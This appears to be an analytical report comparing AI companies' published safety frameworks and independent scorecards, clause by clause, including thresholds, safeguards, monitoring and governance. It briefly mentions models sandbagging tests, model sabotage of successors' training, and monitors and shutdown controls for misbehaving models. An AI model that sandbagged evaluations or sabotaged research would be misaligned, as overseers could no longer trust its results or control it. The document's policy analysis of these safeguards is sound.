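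Companies may game exact tests. If a company knows that a score of 60 will delay its product, it has a reason to train the model until it scores 59, whether or not that makes the model safer. Models can also game tests by deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. Companies can make gaming harder by using several tests and having an outside body keep the questions secret. Vague wording doesn't prevent gaming, because a company that promises only "appropriate" testing can rely on its most reassuring result.

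Firm wording also creates legal exposure. A company that commits to twenty exact deadlines might miss one by a day and face a claim, while a rival that promised "timely" action would not. Laws that penalise companies for breaking their own frameworks strengthen this incentive to write loosely. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may create liability, but argue that frameworks are supposed to provide this kind of accountability. Their argument is convincing when a company wants credit for a promise without any risk if it breaks it. It is less convincing when a company faces a penalty over a trivial slip. That company could, however, add a short grace period and a duty to report lapses, and others could still check whether it kept its promise.

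Legal risk could make checkable promises rarer without making them less informative. In the invented example, suppose lawyers talked most companies out of the checkable promise, so that only 30% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones made it. The estimated chance that a company was careful would still be 75% if it made the promise. But if it declined, the estimate would be about 44% instead of 12.5%, so outsiders could no longer infer much from a company's decision not to promise.

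Competition raises the hardest problem. A company that measures its models against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, must keep its safeguards even after a rival releases an equally dangerous model without any. The company then loses business, and the public may be no safer, because attackers can use the rival's model. The Frontier Model Forum says fixed standards "could handicap development" in this situation, and that companies may be unable to sustain them without industry-wide rules. Anthropic gave a similar reason for no longer promising to pause alone.

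The alternative is to measure only the risk a model adds to what is already available, which can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose companies must add safeguards if a model raises novices' success rate at a dangerous task by 10 percentage points. Four companies release models in turn, each adding 6 points to what novices could do with the previous one. No model reaches the threshold, yet novices' success rate has risen by 24 points. With a fixed baseline, the second model would have crossed the threshold at 12 points.

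The Forum leaves the choice of baseline open. It suggests that companies could promise safeguards at least as strict as the current norm among developers, and share enough information for others to compare them. That would protect a careful company from falling behind, but the promise would require less if the norm became less strict.

The competition argument supports commitments that can change with circumstances, but a company can still state precisely when they will change. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause partly does this. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, but only if it publicly acknowledges the change, keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and judges that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. Whether an increase is "meaningful" is a matter of judgement, but an outsider who learned that OpenAI had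 relaxed its safeguards could check whether it had announced the change.

### What a vague framework can still do

Even a vague framework can help a company organise its work. OpenAI's leadership can ignore the Safety Advisory Group, but someone still has to run the tests and record the results, and a group with a defined role has to consider them. An employee who thinks a launch is premature has a stronger case if they can point to a published company policy rather than only their own misgivings.

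*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares companies' safety frameworks with international risk management standards. It describes the frameworks as agile and credits them with introducing concrete mechanisms such as capability thresholds and evaluation triggers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks may work better for improving a company's own risk management than for letting outsiders hold the company to account.

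Outsiders can't see most of a company's safety work, so that work does little to change what they should expect. Two companies could publish the same vague framework even though one has a well-funded safety team and the other has nobody working on safety. An independent auditor could tell them apart, and Stelling and colleagues note that such an audit can provide accountability even when a company has made no firm public commitments.

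## What the current frameworks say, clause by clause

Anthropic revises its framework far more often than OpenAI. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026, the fifth version since February. OpenAI issued version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. Outside lists can lag behind Anthropic's frequent changes. In June, METR's running list still gave version 3.1, although Anthropic had published version 3.3 in May.

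OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept using those thresholds in the meantime, and on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety* page listed no new framework among its announcements up to 9 November.

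In its December 2025 comparison, METR quoted version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. The wording here for those three companies dates from then, and they may have changed it since.

METR also recorded which of nine elements each of the twelve published frameworks contains. All twelve include deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a process for updates. The least common elements are a commitment to draw out a model's full ability during testing, which seven frameworks include, and conditions for halting development, which eight include. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) have all nine. But METR counts a stated intention the same as a firm number, so two companies with identical entries may have promised very different things.

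### Biological weapons

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic doesn't define "significantly" or give a baseline for measuring the help.

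The threshold for novel weapons is more detailed. The model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps only hundreds, whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic describes the team as well funded, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the weapon as one that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. These details leave less room to disagree about who and what the threshold covers. It remains unclear from them how Anthropic would establish that a model can replace such a specialist, since nobody can safely test this by letting a team try to build the weapon.

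OpenAI's High threshold, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, is easier to check in one respect because its baseline is fixed at the tools of 2021. If OpenAI reported that a model added little to what novices could do with the AI models of 2025, an outsider could point out that it had used the wrong comparison, but still couldn't prove that the help was "meaningful".

Google DeepMind instead uses expected harm, which is the damage an event would do multiplied by its probability. According to the text that METR quotes, a model reaches the threshold if it helps people with low to medium resources in a way that results in additional "expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. That adds 10 expected deaths a year. Readers could disagree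 about whether this reaches the threshold. If "severe scale" describes the increase, 10 deaths is probably too few to count. If it describes the attack, the model has reached the threshold.

Meta starts from threat scenarios. In one, small groups with low or moderate skills can "consistently execute" complex biological laboratory procedures. In others, well-resourced experts scale up production of a high-impact agent or speed up the development of a new one. Meta then asks how far its model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario. The scenarios are concrete, but the word "uniquely" leaves Meta to decide what else is available to an attacker.

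xAI describes its thresholds as quantitative, which ought to make them the easiest to check. An outsider who had both the threshold and the model's score could see whether the model had crossed it. However, the "may utilize" wording lets xAI ignore a bad score without breaking its word.

These differences could change how each company treats the same model. Suppose a company releases a model that gives science graduates substantial help with a known biological weapon, and a rival already sells a model that gives the same help. OpenAI's baseline excludes the rival's model, so the new model would probably reach High. Google DeepMind's baseline also excludes it, but the company would have to estimate the expected harm. Anthropic would first have to choose a baseline. Meta could conclude that its model doesn't "uniquely" enable anything. At xAI, the outcome would depend on a score and on whether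 the company chose to act on it.

#### The safeguards that follow

For known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content), controls on which trusted users may bypass them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security measures. The classifiers must be "at least as robust" as the first ones Anthropic deployed, known as Constitutional Classifiers.

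That is a relative standard, and in principle testers could measure it. They could run the same 1,000 attacks against the original classifiers and the current ones, and count how many succeeded against each. But they would need the original classifiers, and Anthropic doesn't promise anyone access to them. Also, if the original classifiers were weak, equally weak ones would meet the standard. It is still firmer than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, because Anthropic can't weaken its classifiers without breaking it.

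For novel weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider set of uses. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect them early. In a column beside these plans, Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, with safeguards that would probably stop even well-resourced attackers and security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the fourth of five levels on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Although the RAND standard is in Anthropic's policy, Anthropic does not promise there to meet it.

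OpenAI's standard remains "robust and effective safeguards" that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Newer documents add detail about where the safeguards apply. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news site's account of the post, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI installs classifiers against biological misuse before its staff can use a model outside the isolated research environment, and sets them up the same way as for the public. But OpenAI hasn't stated how many attacks the classifiers must stop.

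METR found that the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each include provisions for deployment safeguards and the security of model weights. But SaferAI found no framework with a measurable standard for safeguards. An outsider could tell that these companies had promised protection, but not how much protection would be too little.

#### What the company may not release

OpenAI has the clearest rule of the five on releasing models. It prohibits deploying High models, or further developing Critical ones, until the safeguards meet OpenAI's standard. The November post adds that a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage.

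Anthropic has no equivalent gate for biological weapons. It commits to explaining in its Risk Reports whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Its promises to delay a model depend on what its competitors are doing and on Anthropic having clear or strong evidence about those competitors. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but this doesn't commit it to pausing.

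Meta commits to stop development if a model reaches the company's critical threshold and the risk cannot be mitigated, but Meta itself judges whether mitigation is possible. METR lists conditions for halting deployment in both Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks, but conditions for halting development only in Google DeepMind's.

### Automated AI research

A biological threshold mainly concerns what customers or thieves could do with a model. Automated AI research also creates danger inside the company, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build its successor. A requirement that applies only to public release would not address this danger.

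Anthropic has the most detailed threshold for automated research. A model can cross it in either of two ways, one of which is being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If those employees cost a hypothetical $1 billion a year, a model that could do all their work for $4 billion a year would cross the threshold.

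The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which means that AI advances at double its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and become three times as efficient at using it, which gives a ninefold improvement. Two years at that pace would give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so the rate has doubled if developers achieve that in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily be enough, because other things, such as the supply of chips, also limit progress.

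The July 2026 revision made clear that AI must speed up progress relative to its earlier pace, not just relative to what the pace would have been without AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut progress from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. The tools would have doubled the rate, since two years of threefold progress give a ninefold improvement. But progress would be no faster than before, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It reasons that a steady pace might just continue, and it wants the threshold to mark the point where AI starts to improve itself faster and faster. The choice is defensible, though it means that AI could already be doing a large share of the research before the threshold applies.

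Outsiders can partly check this threshold. They can estimate trends in AI progress, and they could challenge Anthropic if the trend doubled and the company said nothing. But they can't see Anthropic's internal costs, and they might disagree about how much of an acceleration was due to automation. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic has another threshold that a model could reach much earlier. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and independence to plausibly carry out sabotage, for example by manipulating how a company trains their successors. For this threshold, Anthropic mainly promises disclosure, through Risk Reports that will describe what its models can do, how they tend to behave and how it monitors them.

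Once a model crosses the threshold for automated research, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. It also plans to make its own testers better at getting round its safeguards than all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Testers could check whether they had met that goal by counting the serious weaknesses each group found in the same period. Anthropic has not promised to publish the counts, and outsiders could not see the logs.

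The industry-wide column is again stricter. There, Anthropic recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from bypassing the company's rules on how staff may use AI.

OpenAI calls this domain AI self-improvement and applies its High and Critical levels to it. It generally defines High as capabilities that "significantly increase" existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as capabilities that create a risk of a new route "with no ready precedent". At High, OpenAI requires only security controls against theft for this domain, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that only cybersecurity triggers safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour. This gap is surprising because a model that does much of a company's research has many chances to misbehave.

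OpenAI's recent announcements partly fill this gap. 日本時事新聞 reports that before staff use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI also monitors all internal use in which a model operates tools. During research it relies mainly on isolation. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, and a system called Control Room can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

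Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (a form of training by trial and error) on models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. The monitors check every token (a word or part of a word) and are meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Monitoring takes about 20% more computing power.

An auditor with access to OpenAI's systems could measure the 35 seconds, but outsiders can't. These figures also describe OpenAI's current practice rather than a promise to continue it. They would be stronger evidence of a commitment if OpenAI included them in the framework it is now rewriting.

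OpenAI may also set conditions on training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that standard an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. Until it does, it is unclear which missing document would stop a training run.

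Google DeepMind has thresholds for machine learning research. Like its other thresholds, they are defined as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Meta's framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, according to METR, so a model would not cross any of its thresholds just by being able to do all of Meta's research. xAI's framework covers malicious use and loss of control. Loss of control overlaps with automated research but is a different danger, because a model could speed up research enormously while still following instructions.

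### Tests and dates

Anthropic doesn't name an evaluation that would decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so outsiders can't tell in advance which result would count. It does commit to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, so anyone could show that a report was late if more than six months had passed since the last one. Each report must describe the company's models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication.

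These dates apply to the reports, and Anthropic sets no interval for the tests. It does not publish a Risk Report with every new model, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic meets that deadline, because the 30 days start with a decision made in private. Anthropic could also take months to reach that decision without missing the deadline.

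Anthropic must include in its regular Risk Reports any internal model it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if it never sells the model. A rule that applied only at release would miss such a model. The public would learn about it afterwards, possibly months later.

OpenAI tests models before internal use and runs further tests before public release. It publishes the results for its most advanced models in a system card, and outside organisations also test the most capable ones. An outsider can see whether a system card accompanies a release, but can't see when a model moves from research to internal use or whether OpenAI tested it first.

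METR found that Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks both include commitments on when to test a model and on drawing out its full ability. It found neither kind of commitment in xAI's framework.

### Who decides and who can overrule

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Otherwise they have no formal vote on it, although the board keeps its ordinary authority over the chief executive.

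The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, so the same person can decide what an ambiguous clause means and apply it. Anthropic limits this power by letting staff report suspected breaches anonymously and choose a recipient other than the officer. It must also give at least 200 employees the unredacted Risk Report, so they could notice if the public version left out something important. If a reported breach is real and creates a serious safety risk, Anthropic must tell its board but only "may" tell the public.

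OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. According to the text METR quotes, the Safety Advisory Group also approves the threat models behind each threshold, which gives it some influence over what OpenAI tests for. It has a weaker role in the three stages OpenAI set out in November, because it "may" review the decisions made at each stage but doesn't have to.

A reader can identify who was responsible for a decision at both companies, but it is harder to check whether they followed the procedure because the approvals happen in private. METR records accountability measures in all five frameworks, but it counts intentions as well as arrangements already in place.

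### The five frameworks compared

In the table below, "checkable" means an outsider could show a breach from public information. "Partly" means an outsider could check some of the clause, and "judgement" means compliance depends on the company's own opinion. "Present" means METR recorded a clause on the subject; the label doesn't rate how firm the clause is.

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
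|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Version 2, 15 April 2025, with later posts | Version 3.0, as of December 2025 | Frontier AI Framework, as of December 2025 | Risk Management Framework, as of December 2025 |
| Threshold: biology | Judgement: "significantly help" people with basic training | Partly: "meaningful" help for novices, compared with 2021 tools | Partly: added expected harm, compared with no generative AI | Judgement: "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Partly: numerical thresholds that xAI "may utilize" |
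| Threshold: AI research | Partly: replace all researchers, or double the rate of progress | Judgement: "significantly increase" existing risks | Judgement: capabilities sufficient for severe harm | None | None |
| Named evaluation and effort | Judgement: no decisive test named | Judgement: testing "designed to detect" the thresholds | Present (effort) | Present (effort) | Partly: benchmarks, but no clause on effort |
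| Timing | Checkable: Risk Report every three to six months | Partly: tests before each stage, but only public release is visible | Present | Present | None |
| Safeguard standard: biology | Partly: classifiers at least as robust as the originals | Judgement: "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Judgement: no measurable standard | Judgement: no measurable standard | Judgement: metrics that xAI "may utilize" |
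| Safeguard standard: AI research | Partly: internal testers must outperform the public | Judgement: security controls at High | Judgement: no measurable standard | None | None |
| Release gate | Judgement: company weighs benefits against risks | Partly: no High model without safeguards | Present, for deployment and development | Judgement: stop development if it cannot mitigate the risk | Present, for deployment only |
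| Who decides | Partly: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Partly: leadership, which the board may reverse | Present | Present | Present |

Only Anthropic's reporting interval is fully checkable, and it governs disclosure rather than what the company may build or sell. Some of the other marks are close calls, including those for OpenAI's release gate and xAI's biological threshold. Whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough is a matter of judgement, but the gate is partly checkable because releasing a declared High model with no safeguards would be an obvious breach. A published number lets outsiders see that a model has crossed xAI's threshold, but "may utilize" means that they can't call it a breach if xAI then does nothing.

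### Why benchmarks are not a safeguard standard

METR observes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while SaferAI finds that no framework has a measurable safeguard standard. Both can be true, because a company can use numerical benchmarks without saying how much protection is enough.

If a company treats any model that scores above 60% on a virology test as dangerous, outsiders know when it should add safeguards. They still don't know whether a filter that stops half of all attacks is enough or whether it must stop 99%. A measurable safeguard standard would specify the attacks, the effort behind them and the maximum number that may succeed.

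Some benchmarks measure safeguards, for instance by counting how often a model answers questions it should refuse. A limit on that rate would be a measurable standard for refusals, but it would cover only one safeguard and only the questions in the test. A model could refuse all of those questions and still answer them when an attacker rephrased them. The score also wouldn't measure how well the model's weights are protected from theft.

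METR also found no clause on drawing out a model's full ability in either xAI's framework or Magic's. METR had singled out these two companies for their use of numbers, so neither has promised the effort that would make its numbers reliable. Magic describes its capability levels as illustrative, though it commits to developing detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models.

### Stronger clauses at other companies

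Some smaller developers have firmer rules on individual points than the five companies in the table. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, promises an annual external audit. Outsiders could ask each year who carried out the audit and when, and the auditor could check private facts that outsiders can't. How much the public would learn depends on what G42 publishes.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, sets an interval for testing its models, so anyone who knows the dates of two tests could check whether it kept to the schedule. METR found conditions for halting deployment in Naver's framework but no capability thresholds. Naver could therefore test on time and still have considerable freedom to decide what a worrying result means.

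Amazon names the encryption standards it uses to protect its models, so an auditor could check for them without deciding what counts as strong security. But encryption does not protect the weights from an employee who is authorised to use them. Other parts of the framework are much less exact. If a model crosses one of the framework's thresholds, Amazon promises only that the development team will apply "appropriate safeguards".

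Microsoft's four-level scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons distinguishes between kinds of user more clearly than most. A model is rated Medium if it gives some help to an expert working on a known weapon, High if it gives meaningful help to someone with a science education, and Critical if it makes a known weapon much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and use. If results were broken down by skill level, an outsider could compare them with the scale.

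Under Microsoft's framework, a model can qualify as Low, the lowest level, if it does not respond to questions about such weapons or gives only information that is already public. Read literally, this would let a highly capable model qualify as Low because it was trained to refuse. Microsoft could fix this flaw by requiring testers to use a version of the model without refusal training.

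## What the scorecards found and why their rankings differ

Readers who compare clauses one at a time have to decide for themselves which matter most. For example, Anthropic dates its reports more precisely than OpenAI, but OpenAI has the firmer rule on what it may release. The makers of a scorecard decide in advance what matters. They choose criteria, mark every company on each one, and combine the marks into a score. Several groups have published scorecards of AI companies, and their rankings don't all agree.

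### How SaferAI marked twelve frameworks

The most detailed scorecard is SaferAI's study, in which Stelling and colleagues marked twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from a model of risk management that adapts the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each of which counts for a quarter of the total:

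- Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers, including ones that nobody has listed yet, and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and whether it turns that into measurable thresholds for its models and its safeguards.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves, the security of the model's weights, and the monitoring that shows whether both still work.
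- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, who audits the company, and what it tells outsiders.

Each criterion comes with a checklist. One criterion is whether the company has stated the most risk it will accept for each danger, which it can do in words, such as by describing a scenario. Another is whether it has stated the same limit as a probability and a severity. The researchers gave each framework a mark of 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion, with 0% for not mentioning the subject and 100% for exemplary treatment. They then averaged the marks, weighting each criterion by how important they judged it to be.

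Companies lose marks for discretionary language, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Stelling and colleagues argue that a company should decide in its framework how it will respond to a danger before one arises, so that others can examine the plan. On some criteria, companies can also earn marks for outside audits.

The researchers marked only the frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, also counted system cards and research papers, but these may describe something a company did only once, and counting them favors large companies, which publish more of them. For each of the 780 marks (12 frameworks times 65 criteria), the study gives the researchers' reasons, the quotations they relied on, and a suggested improvement.

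### The scores

The table shows the study's scores in per cent. The last column, which is not from the study, gives each company's average without the governance dimension.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 20 |
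| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 11 | 20 | 23 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 24 | 18 | 16 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 22 | 18 | 17 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 | 13 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

The median score is 18%, and no company reaches 50% in any dimension. The criteria describe what industries with decades of practice do, and Stelling and colleagues call them an aspirational benchmark, so Anthropic's score doesn't mean that it is a third of the way to being safe.

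They also calculated that a company would score 51%, almost three times the median, if it adopted the best clause any of the twelve had written on each criterion. That is far above Anthropic's 34% because different companies do well on different criteria. Suppose there were only two criteria, and one company scored 90% and 10% on them while another scored 10% and 90%. Both would average 50%, but a company that copied the better clause on each criterion would average 90%.

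In the real study, such a company would copy its testing schedule from Anthropic (100%), its methods for drawing out a model's full ability from OpenAI (90%), its external audit from G42 (90%), and its protections for model weights from Amazon (74%). On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best clause came from outside the five companies the researchers regard as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI).

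Companies could gain much more by copying each other's clauses on governance than on risk analysis. A company that copied every best clause would score 75% on governance, where the median is 20%, but only 28% on risk analysis, where the median is 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the main problem in governance is that AI companies haven't adopted known practices, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to do good risk analysis for frontier AI.

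The 51% figure is probably a little generous. It uses the highest of twelve marks on each criterion, which favors marks that the researchers set too high. Stelling and colleagues also note that companies outside the frontier may write more ambitious clauses because they face less pressure to carry them out.

Anthropic's score is also out of date because it applies to version 2.2 of the company's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic has since replaced. Version 2.2 earned 100% for its testing schedule because it set an interval between tests in both time and computing power. The current version has no such interval, so it would presumably lose those marks, though it might gain others. SaferAI has rated companies on 65 criteria since at least July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered an earlier release. It updated its ratings again in July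 2026.

### What no company lets outsiders check

None of the twelve companies states its risk tolerance as both a probability and a severity. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. If a company adopted that limit and then estimated a 3% chance for a new model, anyone who saw the estimate would know the model was over the limit. At most, companies state a severity. xAI's figure for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but xAI, like OpenAI, doesn't say how likely such an event must be before it would act. Google DeepMind sets no limit for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) because it regards its thresholds for that danger as exploratory.

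Capability thresholds also rarely include numbers, and eight companies scored 10% or less for them. One of the few exceptions is an OpenAI threshold for AI self-improvement. It applies if, for several months, AI progress equal to the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

No company scored above 10% for having a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering a prohibited question) may succeed. Companies are more precise about protecting their weights from theft. Google DeepMind scored 50% for measurable security standards because it ties its thresholds to RAND's security levels, which an auditor could check. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams can borrow from established cybersecurity practice, while the people who build safeguards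 against misuse have nothing comparable.

All twelve companies scored 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. A company could hire a respected laboratory, persuade it to drop an alarming result, and publish the rest without breaking its framework. No company scored above 25% for letting outsiders help design or vet its evaluations, and only Anthropic reached 50% for letting them repeat the evaluations.

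Some commitments are missing from the frameworks, so companies can't breach them. Eight companies scored 0% and the other four scored 10% on whether they commit to searching for dangers outside their existing categories. Scores for loss-of-control safeguards are nearly as low, with a median of 6%. For these safeguards, companies mostly describe research they hope to do, so an outsider can't tell what protection they would need to have in place, or by when.

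### How the weights decide the order

The order at the top depends on the choice to give the four dimensions equal weight. With equal weights, Anthropic averages 34.25% and OpenAI 33.25%. A reader who cares mainly about which dangers a company covers and how it guards against them might leave out governance. Anthropic's average then falls to about 29% and OpenAI's is about 33%, so OpenAI leads. G42 drops from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

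OpenAI would take the lead if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total and the other three dimensions shared the remaining weight equally. Governance also affects the ranking more than its 25% weight suggests, because companies differ more on it. Their governance scores range from 7% to 49%, compared with 5% to 28% for risk analysis.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends on which of two figures in the study is correct. The summary table gives OpenAI 35% for governance, but the discussion gives it 39%. With the higher figure, both companies would average 34.25%.

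Other parts of the ranking are much more reliable. OpenAI scores higher in all four dimensions than nine of the other eleven companies, all but Anthropic and G42, so it would rank above those nine however the dimensions were weighted. Readers can trust a gap like the one between OpenAI and Cohere, but a difference of one or two points means very little.

Another reason for caution about G42's third place is that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses. Even if the researchers did not favour G42, people who think about risk management in SaferAI's terms would tend to write the clauses that SaferAI looks for. G42 earned the highest mark of any company, 90%, for its management risk committee, its external audits, and its descriptions of how secure its models must be. Readers can compare the published reasons for these marks with G42's text.

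### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index covers much more than safety frameworks. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades, each in the domains closest to their expertise, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters into numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, down to 0 for an F) and averaged them to get each domain grade. The overall grade is the average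 of the six domain grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each.

Only four of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks. They match SaferAI's four dimensions. SaferAI also supplied evidence, but the institute's own panel did the grading. The table compares the panel's framework grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

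| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Main reasons in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | The most detailed framework, with a responsible officer and outside reviews, but a weaker pause commitment |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | Leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, and requirements can change with competitors' behaviour |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Sound use of RAND's security levels, but no clear decision-maker and no audit |
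| Meta | D+ | C- | Strong analysis of threats, but weak on chemical and biological risks, with undisclosed thresholds |
| xAI | D+ | D | Some useful thresholds, but no defined decision-maker or oversight body |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | No framework, but some credit for a dedicated safety team |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | No framework, but some credit for a dedicated safety team |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No framework |
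| Mistral | Not graded | F | No framework |

Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee a much better grade. xAI has one, but its grade is only one step above those of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which don't. The panel regarded xAI's thresholds as "effectively non-binding" because nothing in the framework connects them to a decision.

Anthropic's grade rose between the two editions, although one reviewer thought its retreat from pausing unilaterally had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much that reviewer marked Anthropic down or whether the others disagreed.

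The Future of Life Institute released its last winter edition on 2 December 2025, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Exactly a year later, its home page still listed the July edition, so the July grades appear to be its latest.

#### Mistral's objection

Mistral came last overall and objected to the method. It argued in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the Index penalises companies that release their models' weights. Businesses that use an open-weight model can choose how to adapt it and add safety controls that suit their work. Mistral also argued that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models are a check on that power because independent researchers can examine them.

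The objection is reasonable for some of the indicators. One measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a company that gives its weights away can hardly do. The objection is weaker against the F for safety frameworks, because Mistral promised at Seoul to publish one, and NVIDIA has published one even though it also releases open-weight models. An open-weight developer could say which tests a model must pass before release. Those tests would matter more for Mistral than for most companies, because it can't take back downloaded weights, and although a careful business may add its own controls, somebody planning an attack won't.

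Axios also pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. A strict panel probably lowers every company's grade, so a C+ may partly reflect the panel's standards. Strictness alone would have less effect on the companies' ranking, but the panel's priorities could change it, since reviewers who think a pause commitment is essential will be harder on companies that have weakened theirs.

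### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. The Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead overall, with 2.01 points to Meta's 1.32. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of seven companies by Stein-Perlman (2025), also puts Google DeepMind well ahead, with 20% to Meta's 5%.

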